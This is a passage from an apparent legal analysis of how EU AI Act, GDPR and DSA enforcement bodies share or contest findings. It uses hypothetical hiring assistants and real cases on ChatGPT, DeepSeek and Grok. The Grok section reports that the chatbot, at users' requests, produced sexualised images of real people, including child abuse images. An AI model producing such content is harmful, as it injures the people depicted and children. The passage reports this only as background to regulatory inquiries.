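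If the AI Office received the request on 1 March 2028, its four months to answer would end on 1 July. It could answer by announcing that it intends to use its powers. The Act sets no deadline for the finding, though the Office must report major developments and the outcome. Article 75 gives Portugal no power to suspend the assistant in the meantime. Portugal could still act under other laws, such as its employment law, if they allow it.

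Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a country's market, it must notify that country's national authority. It must also consult national authorities "where appropriate". But the Act gives them no procedure for objecting to the Office's decisions. A member state that disagrees can ask the CJEU to annul a decision, but this is slow.

The AI Office can also end a case without deciding whether the assistant broke the rules. Under Article 75b, the company may offer commitments, for example to retrain the assistant and monitor its results. The Office can make these binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

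If the Office finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, Article 75c requires it to close the case by formal decision. The Act does not specify how that decision affects a national authority still investigating an employer. The duty of sincere cooperation would probably stop the national authority from declaring the assistant itself non-compliant on the same evidence, but the authority could still find that the employer used the assistant wrongly.

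### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Member states can divide their share of the enforcement work among many bodies. In September 2025 the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) announced a distributed model of enforcement with fifteen authorities. They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, the Workplace Relations Commission, the railway regulator, the office that inspects ships and two government ministers. *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies* (Irish Legal News) also lists all fifteen. Ireland still had fifteen in August 2026, according to The Irish Times (2026).

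Some of these bodies now have two roles. The Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR and has duties under the AI Act, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission has duties under both competition law and the AI Act. So a finding by the Data Protection Commission could be made under either the GDPR or the AI Act, and whom it binds depends on which.

The fifteen authorities could also disagree with each other. Suppose an Irish bank uses one system, built on a licensed model, to score both loan and job applicants. According to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*, the Central Bank supervises AI used for financial services, so it would examine the lending. Another authority, presumably the Workplace Relations Commission, would examine the hiring. Both would apply the Act's accuracy requirement to the same software. They might be justified in reaching different conclusions, since a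 system can predict loan defaults well and job performance badly, but they might also disagree about how to test it.

Regulation 2019/1020 requires a country with several authorities to define their duties clearly and set up ways for them to coordinate. The AI Act's procedure for disagreements is meant for authorities in different countries, so it doesn't obviously help when two Irish authorities disagree. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025), the government planned to set up a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the authorities, serve as the single point of contact and provide access to technical expertise. The office would have to persuade the Central Bank to change its mind, unless Irish law also gave the office power to overrule other authorities.

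Euronews (2025) reported that by September 2025 only seven of the 27 member states, including Ireland, had established a single point of contact. The European Parliament and Council later cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The requirements for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices start eight months later.

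### How one country's ban spreads

To illustrate a dispute between countries, suppose that a small Spanish company sells a rival to the hiring assistant, built on a licensed model, in several member states. The first company's two assistants are not good examples because the AI Office supervises the maker of the hiring assistant, and device law has its own procedure for the symptom checker. The dates below are hypothetical.

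In January 2028 the Dutch market surveillance authority has good reason to think that the rival assistant presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the assistant complies with the whole Act. The authority finds that the assistant marks down applicants who have taken parental leave, and that the company did not check its training data for this kind of bias. On 21 January it gives the company ten working days to respond, the minimum under Regulation 2019/1020 except in urgent cases.

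On 7 February the Dutch authority orders the company to correct the assistant or withdraw it. The company gets at most 15 working days, so the deadline is 28 February. Because the assistant is on sale elsewhere, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states.

If the company corrects the assistant, it must do so everywhere in the EU where it has made the assistant available. The dispute procedure starts only if the company fails to take adequate action. If the company complies, a strict authority in one country can therefore change a product across the EU without any other country having a formal chance to object.

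Here the company refuses. On 1 March the Dutch authority provisionally bans the assistant from the Dutch market and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which receive the notice the same day. The notice must describe the breach, the risk, the ban and the company's arguments. The following periods then start to run:

| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited AI practice |
|---|---|---|
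| Notice of the provisional ban arrives | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Period for objections ends | 1 June (three months) | 31 March (30 days) |
| Commission's decision is due if there is a dispute | 1 September (six months) | 30 April (60 days) |

If neither the Commission nor a market surveillance authority in another country objects by 1 June, the Dutch measure "shall be deemed justified". The Dutch finding then binds authorities in the other countries, which must ensure appropriate restrictions on their own markets without undue delay.

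This gives silence a strong legal effect. An authority may stay silent because it agrees, because the assistant isn't sold in its country, or because it has nobody who can test a hiring system. A longer objection period would give more authorities time to check the finding, but it would also keep a dangerous system on sale longer in other countries. The company keeps its procedural rights in any case, so it can still challenge the ban if no authority objects.

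Suppose the Spanish authority objects on 20 May because its own tests found no such bias. Article 81 then applies. The Commission must consult the Dutch authority and the company, evaluate the ban and decide whether it is justified. It has six months from the notice, rather than from the objection, so it must decide by 1 September. The Commission can also open this procedure itself if it considers the ban contrary to EU law.

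If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures against the system, including Spain, whose own authority thought it was fine. If the Commission rejects the ban, the Netherlands must withdraw it.

A rejected ban does not necessarily mean that the assistant complies. The Commission decides whether the Dutch measure was justified, and a measure can be unjustified for reasons other than safety, for instance if a less drastic one would have been enough. Article 81 has no rule for a missed deadline. If 1 September passed without a decision, the Dutch ban would presumably continue in the Netherlands, and Spain would still have no Commission decision to follow.

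The company might instead have argued that its assistant was not high-risk, since Article 6(3) exempts some systems in listed categories if they pose no significant risk. Article 80 lets a national authority reject that classification and order the company to meet the high-risk requirements. If the company does not take adequate action, the same provisional measures and periods for objection apply. Countries can therefore use this procedure to dispute which rules apply to a system as well as whether it meets them.

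### The presumption before the Commission decides

Between 1 March and 1 June, authorities in other member states start from the first authority's finding. Under Article 11(9) of Regulation 2019/1020, products that one country's authority has found non-compliant "shall be presumed to be non-compliant" by authorities in other member states. The presumption does not apply where another country's authority has done its own investigation and reached the opposite conclusion, after considering anything the company submitted.

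An objection sends the case to the Commission, and the AI Act does not require the objecting authority to have tested anything. But an objection based only on legal argument leaves the presumption in place. To remove the presumption, an authority has to investigate and reach the opposite conclusion, as Spain did in the example. It doesn't have to repeat all of the Dutch work, because it can use evidence that another country's authority has used, without further formalities.

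The wording suggests that one contrary investigation ends the presumption of non-compliance for every authority, since the presumption applies unless "a relevant market surveillance authority in another Member State" has concluded otherwise. Article 16(7) of the same regulation supports this reading, because it requires other authorities to act against the product where the safeguard procedure has upheld the ban or where no authority elsewhere has reached the contrary conclusion. Once Spain has cleared the assistant, Italy and Poland no longer have to presume that the Dutch authority was right, although they may still agree with it.

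Article 16(7) is less clear about timing, because it sets no deadline for reaching the contrary conclusion. On a strict reading, Italy would have to act as soon as it learned of the Dutch ban if nobody had yet cleared the assistant. The three-month period in the AI Act would then serve little purpose. Article 11(9) applies without prejudice to procedures such as the one in Articles 79 and 81, so the better reading is probably that Italy starts from the presumption but need not restrict the assistant until the period ends.

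The presumption works only against a product, so a favourable finding from one authority helps a company much less than an unfavourable one hurts it. If the Spanish authority had examined the assistant first and found it compliant, the Dutch authority would not have had to presume that it was. The Dutch authority would have had to take "due account" of test reports or certificates from accredited assessment bodies, but it could still have reached its own conclusion.

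Countries can also disagree when one asks another for help. If the Dutch authority needs measures in Spain that do not already follow from its ban, it can ask the Spanish authority to take them. The Spanish authority must normally act without delay. It may refuse only if the Dutch authority supplied too little information, if the work would substantially impair its own activities, or if it considers the request contrary to EU product law.

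### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

An authority can conclude that a high-risk system meets every requirement of the Act and still order changes. Suppose a company that makes an AI system for assessing video interviews documents its data properly, tests for bias and reaches the required accuracy. After a year of use, most of the remaining errors turn out to affect deaf applicants. Article 82 lets the authority, after consulting the relevant rights body, treat this as a risk to fundamental rights and require the company to remove the risk throughout the EU.

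Article 82 makes sense because legislators cannot foresee every way a system might cause harm. It also makes disagreement between authorities more likely. If they dispute whether a company tested its data, they can at least look at the tests, but they have to judge whether the remaining risk to deaf applicants is acceptable, and two competent authorities might reasonably differ.

Yet the procedure for settling such disputes is looser than the one in Articles 79 and 81. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then evaluates the measure, decides whether it is justified and may propose a different one. Article 82 has no deadline for this decision and no rule that silence makes the measure justified. It also lacks Article 81's express requirement that all member states impose restrictions once the Commission finds the measure justified.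 The company's duty to correct its system across the EU partly makes up for this only if the company complies.

The presumption in Regulation 2019/1020 does not obviously apply either, because it covers products found to be non-compliant, while Article 82 applies to systems that comply with the AI Act. Another country's authority may therefore have to assess the danger itself.

### When product law takes over

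For many regulated products, authorities will use the procedures in the product's own law instead of those in Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act. Article 74(4) requires this when the product law's procedures provide an equivalent level of protection and have the same objective. Medical-device law has its own procedure for dangerous devices, so a dispute about wrong advice from the symptom checker would probably follow that procedure.

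The condition about objectives could still be hard to apply. Article 79 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. If the symptom checker misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, that is a health risk and possibly also discrimination. A procedure designed to keep patients safe may not have the same objective as one that also protects equal treatment, and Article 74(4) does not specify who decides whether it does. The choice of procedure matters because the two may have different objection periods or different routes to a Commission decision.

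The 2026 changes took machinery almost entirely out of this system. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply, not including Articles 74 to 82. If a factory robot's AI safety component fails to notice workers, the authorities decide under machinery law.

The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards can rely on them to show compliance with the corresponding machinery requirements. The robot may therefore have to meet much the same safety rules as before, but they would be enforced through a different procedure.

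Aviation changed less because it was already in Section B, along with cars. Legislators added references to the AI Act to seven articles of the EU's aviation law. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules under those articles, it must take the high-risk requirements into account where AI is a safety component. The amendment's explanatory text says this should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities or enforcement. An aviation authority assessing cockpit AI must therefore apply aviation rules that reflect the AI Act, and a market surveillance authority cannot use Article 79 to overrule it.

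For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may also lift individual AI Act requirements if the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must adopt the necessary rules by 2 August 2027. This could reduce the number of questions that fall under both laws, but it would not change which authority answers them.

### Enforcement so far

No use of Articles 79 to 82 against an AI system appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because the procedure has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and the high-risk requirements, which would cause most disputes, do not apply yet. For now, national authorities can mainly enforce the transparency rules and the prohibitions. The newest prohibition, which covers AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on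 2 December. It may well lead to an early test of the 30-day period, since countries will probably largely agree about the harm but could disagree about whether a company's safeguards were adequate.

The visible activity has been at EU level and has concerned models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries fall within the Commission's exclusive powers over models, so they do not show how it would settle a dispute between national authorities.

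The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new enforcement powers were about to begin. Staff outside that unit might also handle a complaint about a hiring assistant. The amended Act requires adequate resources for the Office, but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. If requests from national authorities outgrow those resources, the Office can still meet the four-month deadline by announcing an investigation and then taking years to finish it.

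## Does a finding under the AI Act bind a privacy, equality or platform regulator?

If nobody objects in time to the Dutch ban on the Spanish company's hiring assistant, the ban stands and market surveillance authorities across the EU must restrict the assistant. Even in the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the equality body do not have to accept that the assistant breaks any rule. The presumption of non-compliance in Regulation 2019/1020 doesn't bind them, because it applies only between market surveillance authorities.

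The AI Act requires its authorities to inform other regulators, share documents with them and sometimes consult them before acting. It does not require a privacy, equality or platform regulator to follow an AI authority's findings, or an AI authority to follow theirs. A finding under one law can still have consequences under another, most clearly when a privacy decision contradicts what a company has declared under the AI Act.

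### What the Act leaves to privacy law

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU privacy law applies to all personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, the Act does not affect the GDPR, the equivalent rules for police forces and EU institutions, or the directive on confidential communications, with two exceptions. Article 4a covers the use of sensitive data to correct bias, and Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the development of a new system.

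Apart from these exceptions, a privacy authority applies the GDPR to an AI system as it would to any other software. If a market surveillance authority found that the Spanish assistant was well protected against hackers, that would not settle whether the company had a lawful ground for collecting applicants' CVs.

Article 4a causes more trouble because two authorities may have to apply the same sentence. Suppose the company uses applicants' ethnicity to check whether its assistant ranks some groups too low. The Spanish market surveillance authority reviews the check and accepts the company's explanation that synthetic data would not have worked. An applicant then complains to the Spanish privacy authority, which has to decide whether the company could lawfully use this data. That depends on Article 4a, so the privacy authority must also decide whether synthetic data would have worked.

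The Act doesn't specify whose answer prevails. Under the reasoning in *Meta*, the privacy authority should consult the market surveillance authority, because it is applying a provision of the statute that the other authority enforces. But the market surveillance authority was deciding when a company may use sensitive data, and the EU Charter requires independent authorities to supervise the use of personal data. Either authority could plausibly claim the right to decide, and a court would probably have to settle it.

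For platforms, Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the DSA's rules on when a service is liable for what its users post. It does not mention the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks, but that omission does not give an AI Act finding any force under them.

### Duties to share, test and consult

The AI Act's fundamental-rights bodies include privacy authorities and equality bodies. Its main duties towards them and towards competition authorities are these:

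| When | What the market surveillance authority must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports a serious incident that breached fundamental rights | Inform the rights bodies | 73(7) |
| Once a year | Report anything of potential interest under competition law to the Commission and the national competition authorities | 74(2) |
| A rights body needs documents about a high-risk system to do its job | Provide them, and get them from the company if necessary | 77(1) and (1a) |
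| The documents don't show whether a breach occurred | Organise technical tests if the rights body makes a reasoned request | 77(3) |
| An evaluation reveals a risk to fundamental rights | Inform the rights bodies and "fully cooperate" with them | 79(2) |
| The authority is about to find that a compliant high-risk system is still dangerous | Consult the relevant rights body | 82(1) |

The right to request tests may do the most to prevent disagreements. If older applicants complain to an equality body about the Spanish assistant, and the company's documents show that it tested only for differences between men and women, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for tests by age. The authority must organise them within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Both then have the same results, even if one concludes that the assistant meets the AI Act's requirements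 and the other that employers who use it are discriminating.

Since the 2026 amendments, rights bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority. This gives them a single contact, but they depend on how quickly that authority responds. A rights body may obtain only the documents it needs for its mandate, and Article 77 leaves open who decides which documents those are. But the article preserves each body's "competences, tasks, powers and independence", so a privacy authority can still use its GDPR powers to demand documents directly from the company.

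Article 77 is also limited to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The symptom checker is high-risk because it is a medical device, so an equality body that suspects it of missing heart attacks in women cannot use Article 77 to get its documents or have it tested. The duty to cooperate in Article 79 might not help either, because device law's own procedure may replace that article. The equality body should still hear about some problems, since the AI Act requires makers of AI medical devices to report incidents that breach fundamental rights.

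Article 77's duties may not apply to the AI Office, which supervises the hiring assistant. The article places them on market surveillance authorities, which the Act defines as national bodies, and does not mention the Office. However, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over this assistant, and a court might decide that the duties come with the powers. If they don't, a Portuguese equality body would have to ask the Portuguese authority that supervises employers, which could then request documents from the company. The Act is clearer on serious incidents, where the AI Office also has the duty to inform rights bodies.

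Articles 79 and 82 involve rights bodies more directly in the market surveillance authority's decision. Under Article 79, the authority can make its finding "in cooperation with" a rights body. But under the Act, only the market surveillance authority can order the company to correct or withdraw the system. An equality body that considers an assistant discriminatory cannot force the authority to give that order, but it can still pursue an employer under equality law, even if the authority is satisfied with the system.

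The duty to consult under Article 82 is similarly limited, since the market surveillance authority can consult the rights body and then disagree with it. If the authority skips the consultation, the company could presumably challenge the order as procedurally flawed.

Competition authorities receive only an annual report from the market surveillance authority. Unless that authority chooses to write sooner, they could learn of an AI company's suspicious contract terms many months after it found them. For certain banks, by contrast, the national authority "should report, without delay" anything that may matter to the European Central Bank's supervision of them.

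### If the AI authority clears the system first

Suppose the Spanish market surveillance authority finds that the hiring assistant meets all the AI Act's requirements. A year later, the Spanish privacy authority finds that the company trained it on CVs collected without a lawful ground, and orders the company to stop using them.

The company must obey, and the earlier clearance is no defence because it concerned a different question. The market surveillance authority does not have to withdraw its finding, since the assistant may still be accurate, secure and properly documented.

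The privacy authority cannot overrule the clearance, but its order can force the company to seek a new one. If the company retrains the assistant without the CVs, the new version may perform worse for some groups. If the retraining was unplanned and affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, the Act treats it as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment.

The same separation applies in equality law. Even if a company has tested its assistant for bias as thoroughly as the AI Act requires, an employer may use it in a way that puts disabled applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. The test results are useful evidence for the equality body, but they do not settle whether the employer discriminated.

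### If the privacy authority finds a breach first

A GDPR breach does not automatically mean that a system violates the AI Act's high-risk requirements. But it can affect the declaration of conformity, the document in which the maker of a high-risk system states that the system meets the rules. If the system processes personal data, Annex V of the Act requires the declaration to state that the system complies with the GDPR.

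If a privacy authority has found that the Spanish assistant itself does not comply, that statement looks false. Under Article 83, a market surveillance authority that finds a company's declaration incorrectly drawn up must require the company to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the market. A privacy finding could therefore lead to a ban under the AI Act, even if the assistant had passed every test of accuracy and bias.

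It is uncertain how widely this route applies. Article 83 is headed "Formal non-compliance", so "correctly" might mean only that the declaration contains all the required statements, whether or not they are true. It also matters who broke the GDPR. An employer keeping rejected applicants' data for too long is little evidence that the company that made the assistant declared something false.

The market surveillance authority would also have to decide whether to accept the privacy authority's conclusion. Under the reasoning in *Meta*, it probably could not depart from that conclusion, because the question is one of privacy law. The conclusion would then be nearly binding, although the AI Act never describes it that way.

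A finding under the AI Act has no equivalent effect on a privacy, equality or platform regulator. If the Dutch market surveillance authority finds that the Spanish assistant marks down people who have taken parental leave, a privacy authority might take this as a sign that the company processed their data unfairly, but the privacy authority would still have to explain why that breaks the GDPR.

### What the authorities promise one another

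The privacy authorities want to cooperate without giving up any of their powers. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), who heads the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), told members of the European Parliament that the AI Act "does not affect in any way" the powers of rights authorities. He pointed out that privacy authorities can also examine systems that are not high-risk, and that these systems may fall outside a market surveillance authority's competence. He added that the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had supported closer cooperation with market surveillance authorities in Joint Opinion 1/2026, their response to the proposed amendments.

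For EU institutions, the EDPS is the privacy authority, the market surveillance authority and the certifier of some biometric systems, so it has to manage the division between these roles internally. It has set up an AI Act unit separate from its privacy staff, and it lists itself, in its privacy role, among the rights authorities that unit must cooperate with. In March it was considering new internal rules on how the two sides should cooperate while staying independent. If the AI Act unit cleared an EU agency's system and the privacy staff found it unlawful, the EDPS would presumably have to issue both findings.

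When the Commission proposed a larger role for the AI Office in November 2025, it argued that this would make the governance of AI less fragmented. A single supervisor for the hiring assistant does prevent 27 national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the maker's duties under the AI Act. But it does not change the powers of the privacy and equality authorities, and Wiewiórowski told the members that the EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act. The EDPB can settle certain disputes between privacy authorities, but no comparable body can settle one between a privacy authority and the AI Office, so that dispute is left to the courts.

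The planned joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR could at least set out when authorities should consult each other and how they should exchange evidence before they reach that point. They could not make one authority's finding binding on another, which would need legislation or a CJEU ruling. Wiewiórowski said in March 2026 that the EDPB and the Commission had decided to develop the guidelines, so there was then no agreed text on conflicting decisions.

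The guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, which the EDPB adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, give an idea of what to expect. Their duty of mutual consultation covers even data protection authorities with no formal role under the DSA. But the guidelines give authorities less reason to consult each other if each can decide its case under its own law alone.

The EDPB also says in the guidelines that a very large platform that identifies a systemic risk under the DSA will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's formal study of a risky use of personal data. A platform regulator's finding about risk can therefore be relevant to a privacy case, but the EDPB says only that an assessment is probably required, so the decision stays with the privacy authority.

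The Commission and the EDPB are preparing similar guidelines on the DMA. Their exchange over Google's search data was also a consultation, and neither had to follow the other's view.

### Four inquiries into Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available within the social network X and as a separate service. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked it to alter photos of real people, and it produced images of those people undressed or in sexual poses. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, it produced and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children on X. Four regulators opened inquiries within six weeks.

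Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, was the first to open an investigation, on 12 January 2026. It asked whether X's Irish company had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected users from it and kept children away from pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. British online safety law generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom was, however, considering a case about xAI's age checks.

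The Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation under the DSA. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This includes whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing those functions, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helped prepare the case and is taking part in it.

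The two privacy authorities are investigating the use of personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February to establish whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built safeguards into Grok against harmful images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead authority for X in the EU, announced its inquiry on 17 February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using the data, put safeguards in place by design and carried out the required impact assessment.

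By early December 2026, none of the four appears to have published a decision on whether X or xAI broke the law. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treated the Commission's case as undecided. The ICO had no view on the evidence when it opened its case, and the Irish authority has not announced a result.

Ofcom has disclosed the most. It told X that accounts without a completed age check could in some circumstances still see pornography that should have required one. X changed its system immediately, so in October Ofcom stopped pursuing the child-protection part of the case and concentrated on illegal content. X's change solved a safety problem, but Ofcom made no finding on child protection that another authority could follow or reject.

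No authority has yet relied on another's finding about Grok, because there has been none to rely on. But Ofcom and the ICO both reported close contact with each other, and the ICO also plans to work with foreign authorities. The Irish privacy authority didn't mention the Commission's inquiry when it announced its own, though the two bodies may well have talked.

Their questions overlap enough that a finding by one could help another without deciding its case:

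| Possible finding | How another authority could use it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: X failed to assess Grok's risks | The Irish privacy authority could treat it as a sign that an impact assessment was mandatory | Whether X carried one out, and whether it had a lawful ground for using the photos |
| Irish privacy authority: X had no lawful ground for using the photos | The European Commission could treat it as evidence of a risk to privacy | Whether X took reasonable steps to reduce that risk |
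| ICO: Grok lacked proper safeguards | Ofcom could use it to explain how the images reached X | Whether X assessed the danger and removed illegal images quickly |

Making findings binding would not always help, because one regulator's finding does not extend another's powers. If the ICO found that the separate Grok service had unlawfully turned people's photos into sexual images, Ofcom could accept that finding in full and still lack the power to act against the service.

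A Commission finding that X should have assessed Grok under the DSA would likewise not establish whether X or xAI is responsible for the photos under the GDPR. That depends on who decided why and how to process them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the DSA never assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

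None of these cases involves a finding under the AI Act. The two British inquiries fall outside EU law, and the Act's ban on systems that create intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December, long after the images that prompted the inquiries. If Grok produced such images on X now, the AI Office would have exclusive competence over its maker under the Act, because Grok is integrated into a very large platform.

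The Commission, which includes the AI Office, would then enforce both laws. Even so, a finding that Grok broke the ban would not by itself prove that X had failed to assess its risks under the DSA. The Commission might also have to gather some evidence twice because of the limit on reusing evidence from AI Act investigations.

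## When does one privacy authority's decision about an AI system bind the others?

The four authorities investigating Grok apply different laws, but EU privacy authorities all apply the GDPR, so when two of them disagree about an AI system, they give opposite answers to the same legal question. Under the GDPR, one lead authority runs a cross-border case, the others may object to its draft decision, and the EDPB settles any remaining dispute with a decision that binds them all.

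The disputes over ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's AI training did not end that way. Their outcomes depended more on whether the company had an establishment in the EU, how fast an authority acted, and what authorities said outside formal decisions.

### From a draft to a binding decision

Suppose the Spanish company trained its hiring assistant on CVs from applicants in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. The company's main establishment is in Spain, so the Spanish privacy authority leads the case under Article 56 of the GDPR. An applicant in Rotterdam can still complain to the Dutch authority, but the Spanish authority normally investigates.

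Articles 60 and 65 set out what happens next:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Spanish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned | "Without delay", with no fixed period |
| The other authorities may raise "relevant and reasoned" objections | Four weeks |
| If the Spanish authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others may object again | Two weeks |
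| If it rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the EDPB, which decides by a two-thirds majority | One month, or two in complex cases |
| If the EDPB cannot reach that majority, it decides by simple majority | Two more weeks |
| The Spanish authority adopts a final decision based on the EDPB's decision | One month |

If nobody objects within four weeks, the draft binds the Spanish authority and all the others concerned. If the Spanish draft found that the company had no lawful ground for using the CVs, the Dutch authority could not later decide that it had one. A lack of objections has a similar effect on national bans under the AI Act.

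An objection must explain why the draft would put people's rights at significant risk. The Dutch authority might object that the draft requires a clearer privacy notice but lets the company keep the CVs. If the EDPB upheld this objection, the Spanish authority would have to change its decision even if it still disagreed. The EDPB rules only on the objections, so the lead authority still decides everything that nobody contested.

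The EDPB also issues opinions under Article 64. These do not bind authorities in the same way, but if an authority does not follow one, another authority concerned or the Commission can ask the EDPB for a binding decision under Article 65.

### When another authority may act alone

The Belgian privacy authority tested the limits of this system in a case about Facebook's tracking of internet users in Belgium. It sued in 2015, before the GDPR applied. Under the GDPR, Ireland's privacy authority became the lead authority for Facebook, and the company argued that the Belgian authority could no longer pursue the case.

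The CJEU ruled on this in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19) on 15 June 2021. An authority that is not the lead may take a company to its own country's courts over cross-border processing only if the GDPR gives it the power to act in that situation and it follows the GDPR's cooperation procedures. The main situations are these:

- The case concerns only an establishment in the authority's own country, or substantially affects people only there, and the lead authority does not take it over.
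- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.
- The authority needs to act urgently to protect people's rights.

The Court also held that a lead authority must cooperate sincerely with the others and may not ignore their views. If it fails to answer a formal request for assistance within a month, the requesting authority can take temporary measures without having to prove urgency.

Under Article 66, an authority can act immediately in exceptional circumstances, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks by simple majority.

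This route has worked against Meta in a case about advertising. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, temporarily banned some of Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023. Meta's lead authority, in Ireland, had not imposed such a ban itself, but Norway's measure led to a binding decision in October, when the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

### ChatGPT before and after OpenAI's move to Ireland

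A company has a lead authority under the GDPR only if it has an establishment in the EU. The GDPR also applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU from abroad. If such a company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory, and no authority's decision binds the others.

OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports about a technical fault on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered the company to take several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante let ChatGPT return after OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and offered EU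 users a form to keep their data out of training, IAPP reported in *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them, but its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views.

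OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The DPC became the lead authority from that date. The Garante had started penalty proceedings 20 days earlier and continued with them. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown a lawful ground for training on personal data, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking users' ages.

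The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Garante had argued that it remained competent for violations completed before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to report the March 2023 data breach. It had sent Ireland only the files on continuing violations.

The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company gains its main or only EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes the issue as mainly concerning continuing breaches, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also found the Garante's approach impractical, because a court would have to examine each breach in detail before it knew which authority could decide the case. Several authorities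 might then handle parts of the same case.

These are sensible reasons for having one authority, but the legal basis is weaker than the result suggests. The court itself called the 2019 opinion soft law, and the GDPR does not expressly regulate a change of establishment during a case. A single judge also decided the case at first instance, and only the CJEU could settle the point for the whole EU.

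The ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to open an office in a country whose authority it prefers. But the Garante could have avoided the problem by deciding within the ten and a half months between its first order and Ireland's takeover, when there was no lead authority.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court, in its judgment, never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Garante's findings therefore bind nobody, though no court has found them wrong. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European privacy authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026.

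### DeepSeek and the app stores

The Chinese company that operates the chatbot DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so no EU privacy authority takes the lead in overseeing it. Italy again acted first in January 2025, after millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek within days. Its privacy authority, the Garante (2026), restricted how the two Chinese companies that run the service could process Italian users' data. That order was still in force in March 2026, but it never applied outside Italy.

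The Berlin privacy authority therefore had to reach its own conclusion. It found that DeepSeek was illegally transferring users' chats, files and location data to China (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data remains properly protected, and DeepSeek had not convinced the authority that it would. On 6 May 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or remove its apps from the German app stores, but the company did not comply.

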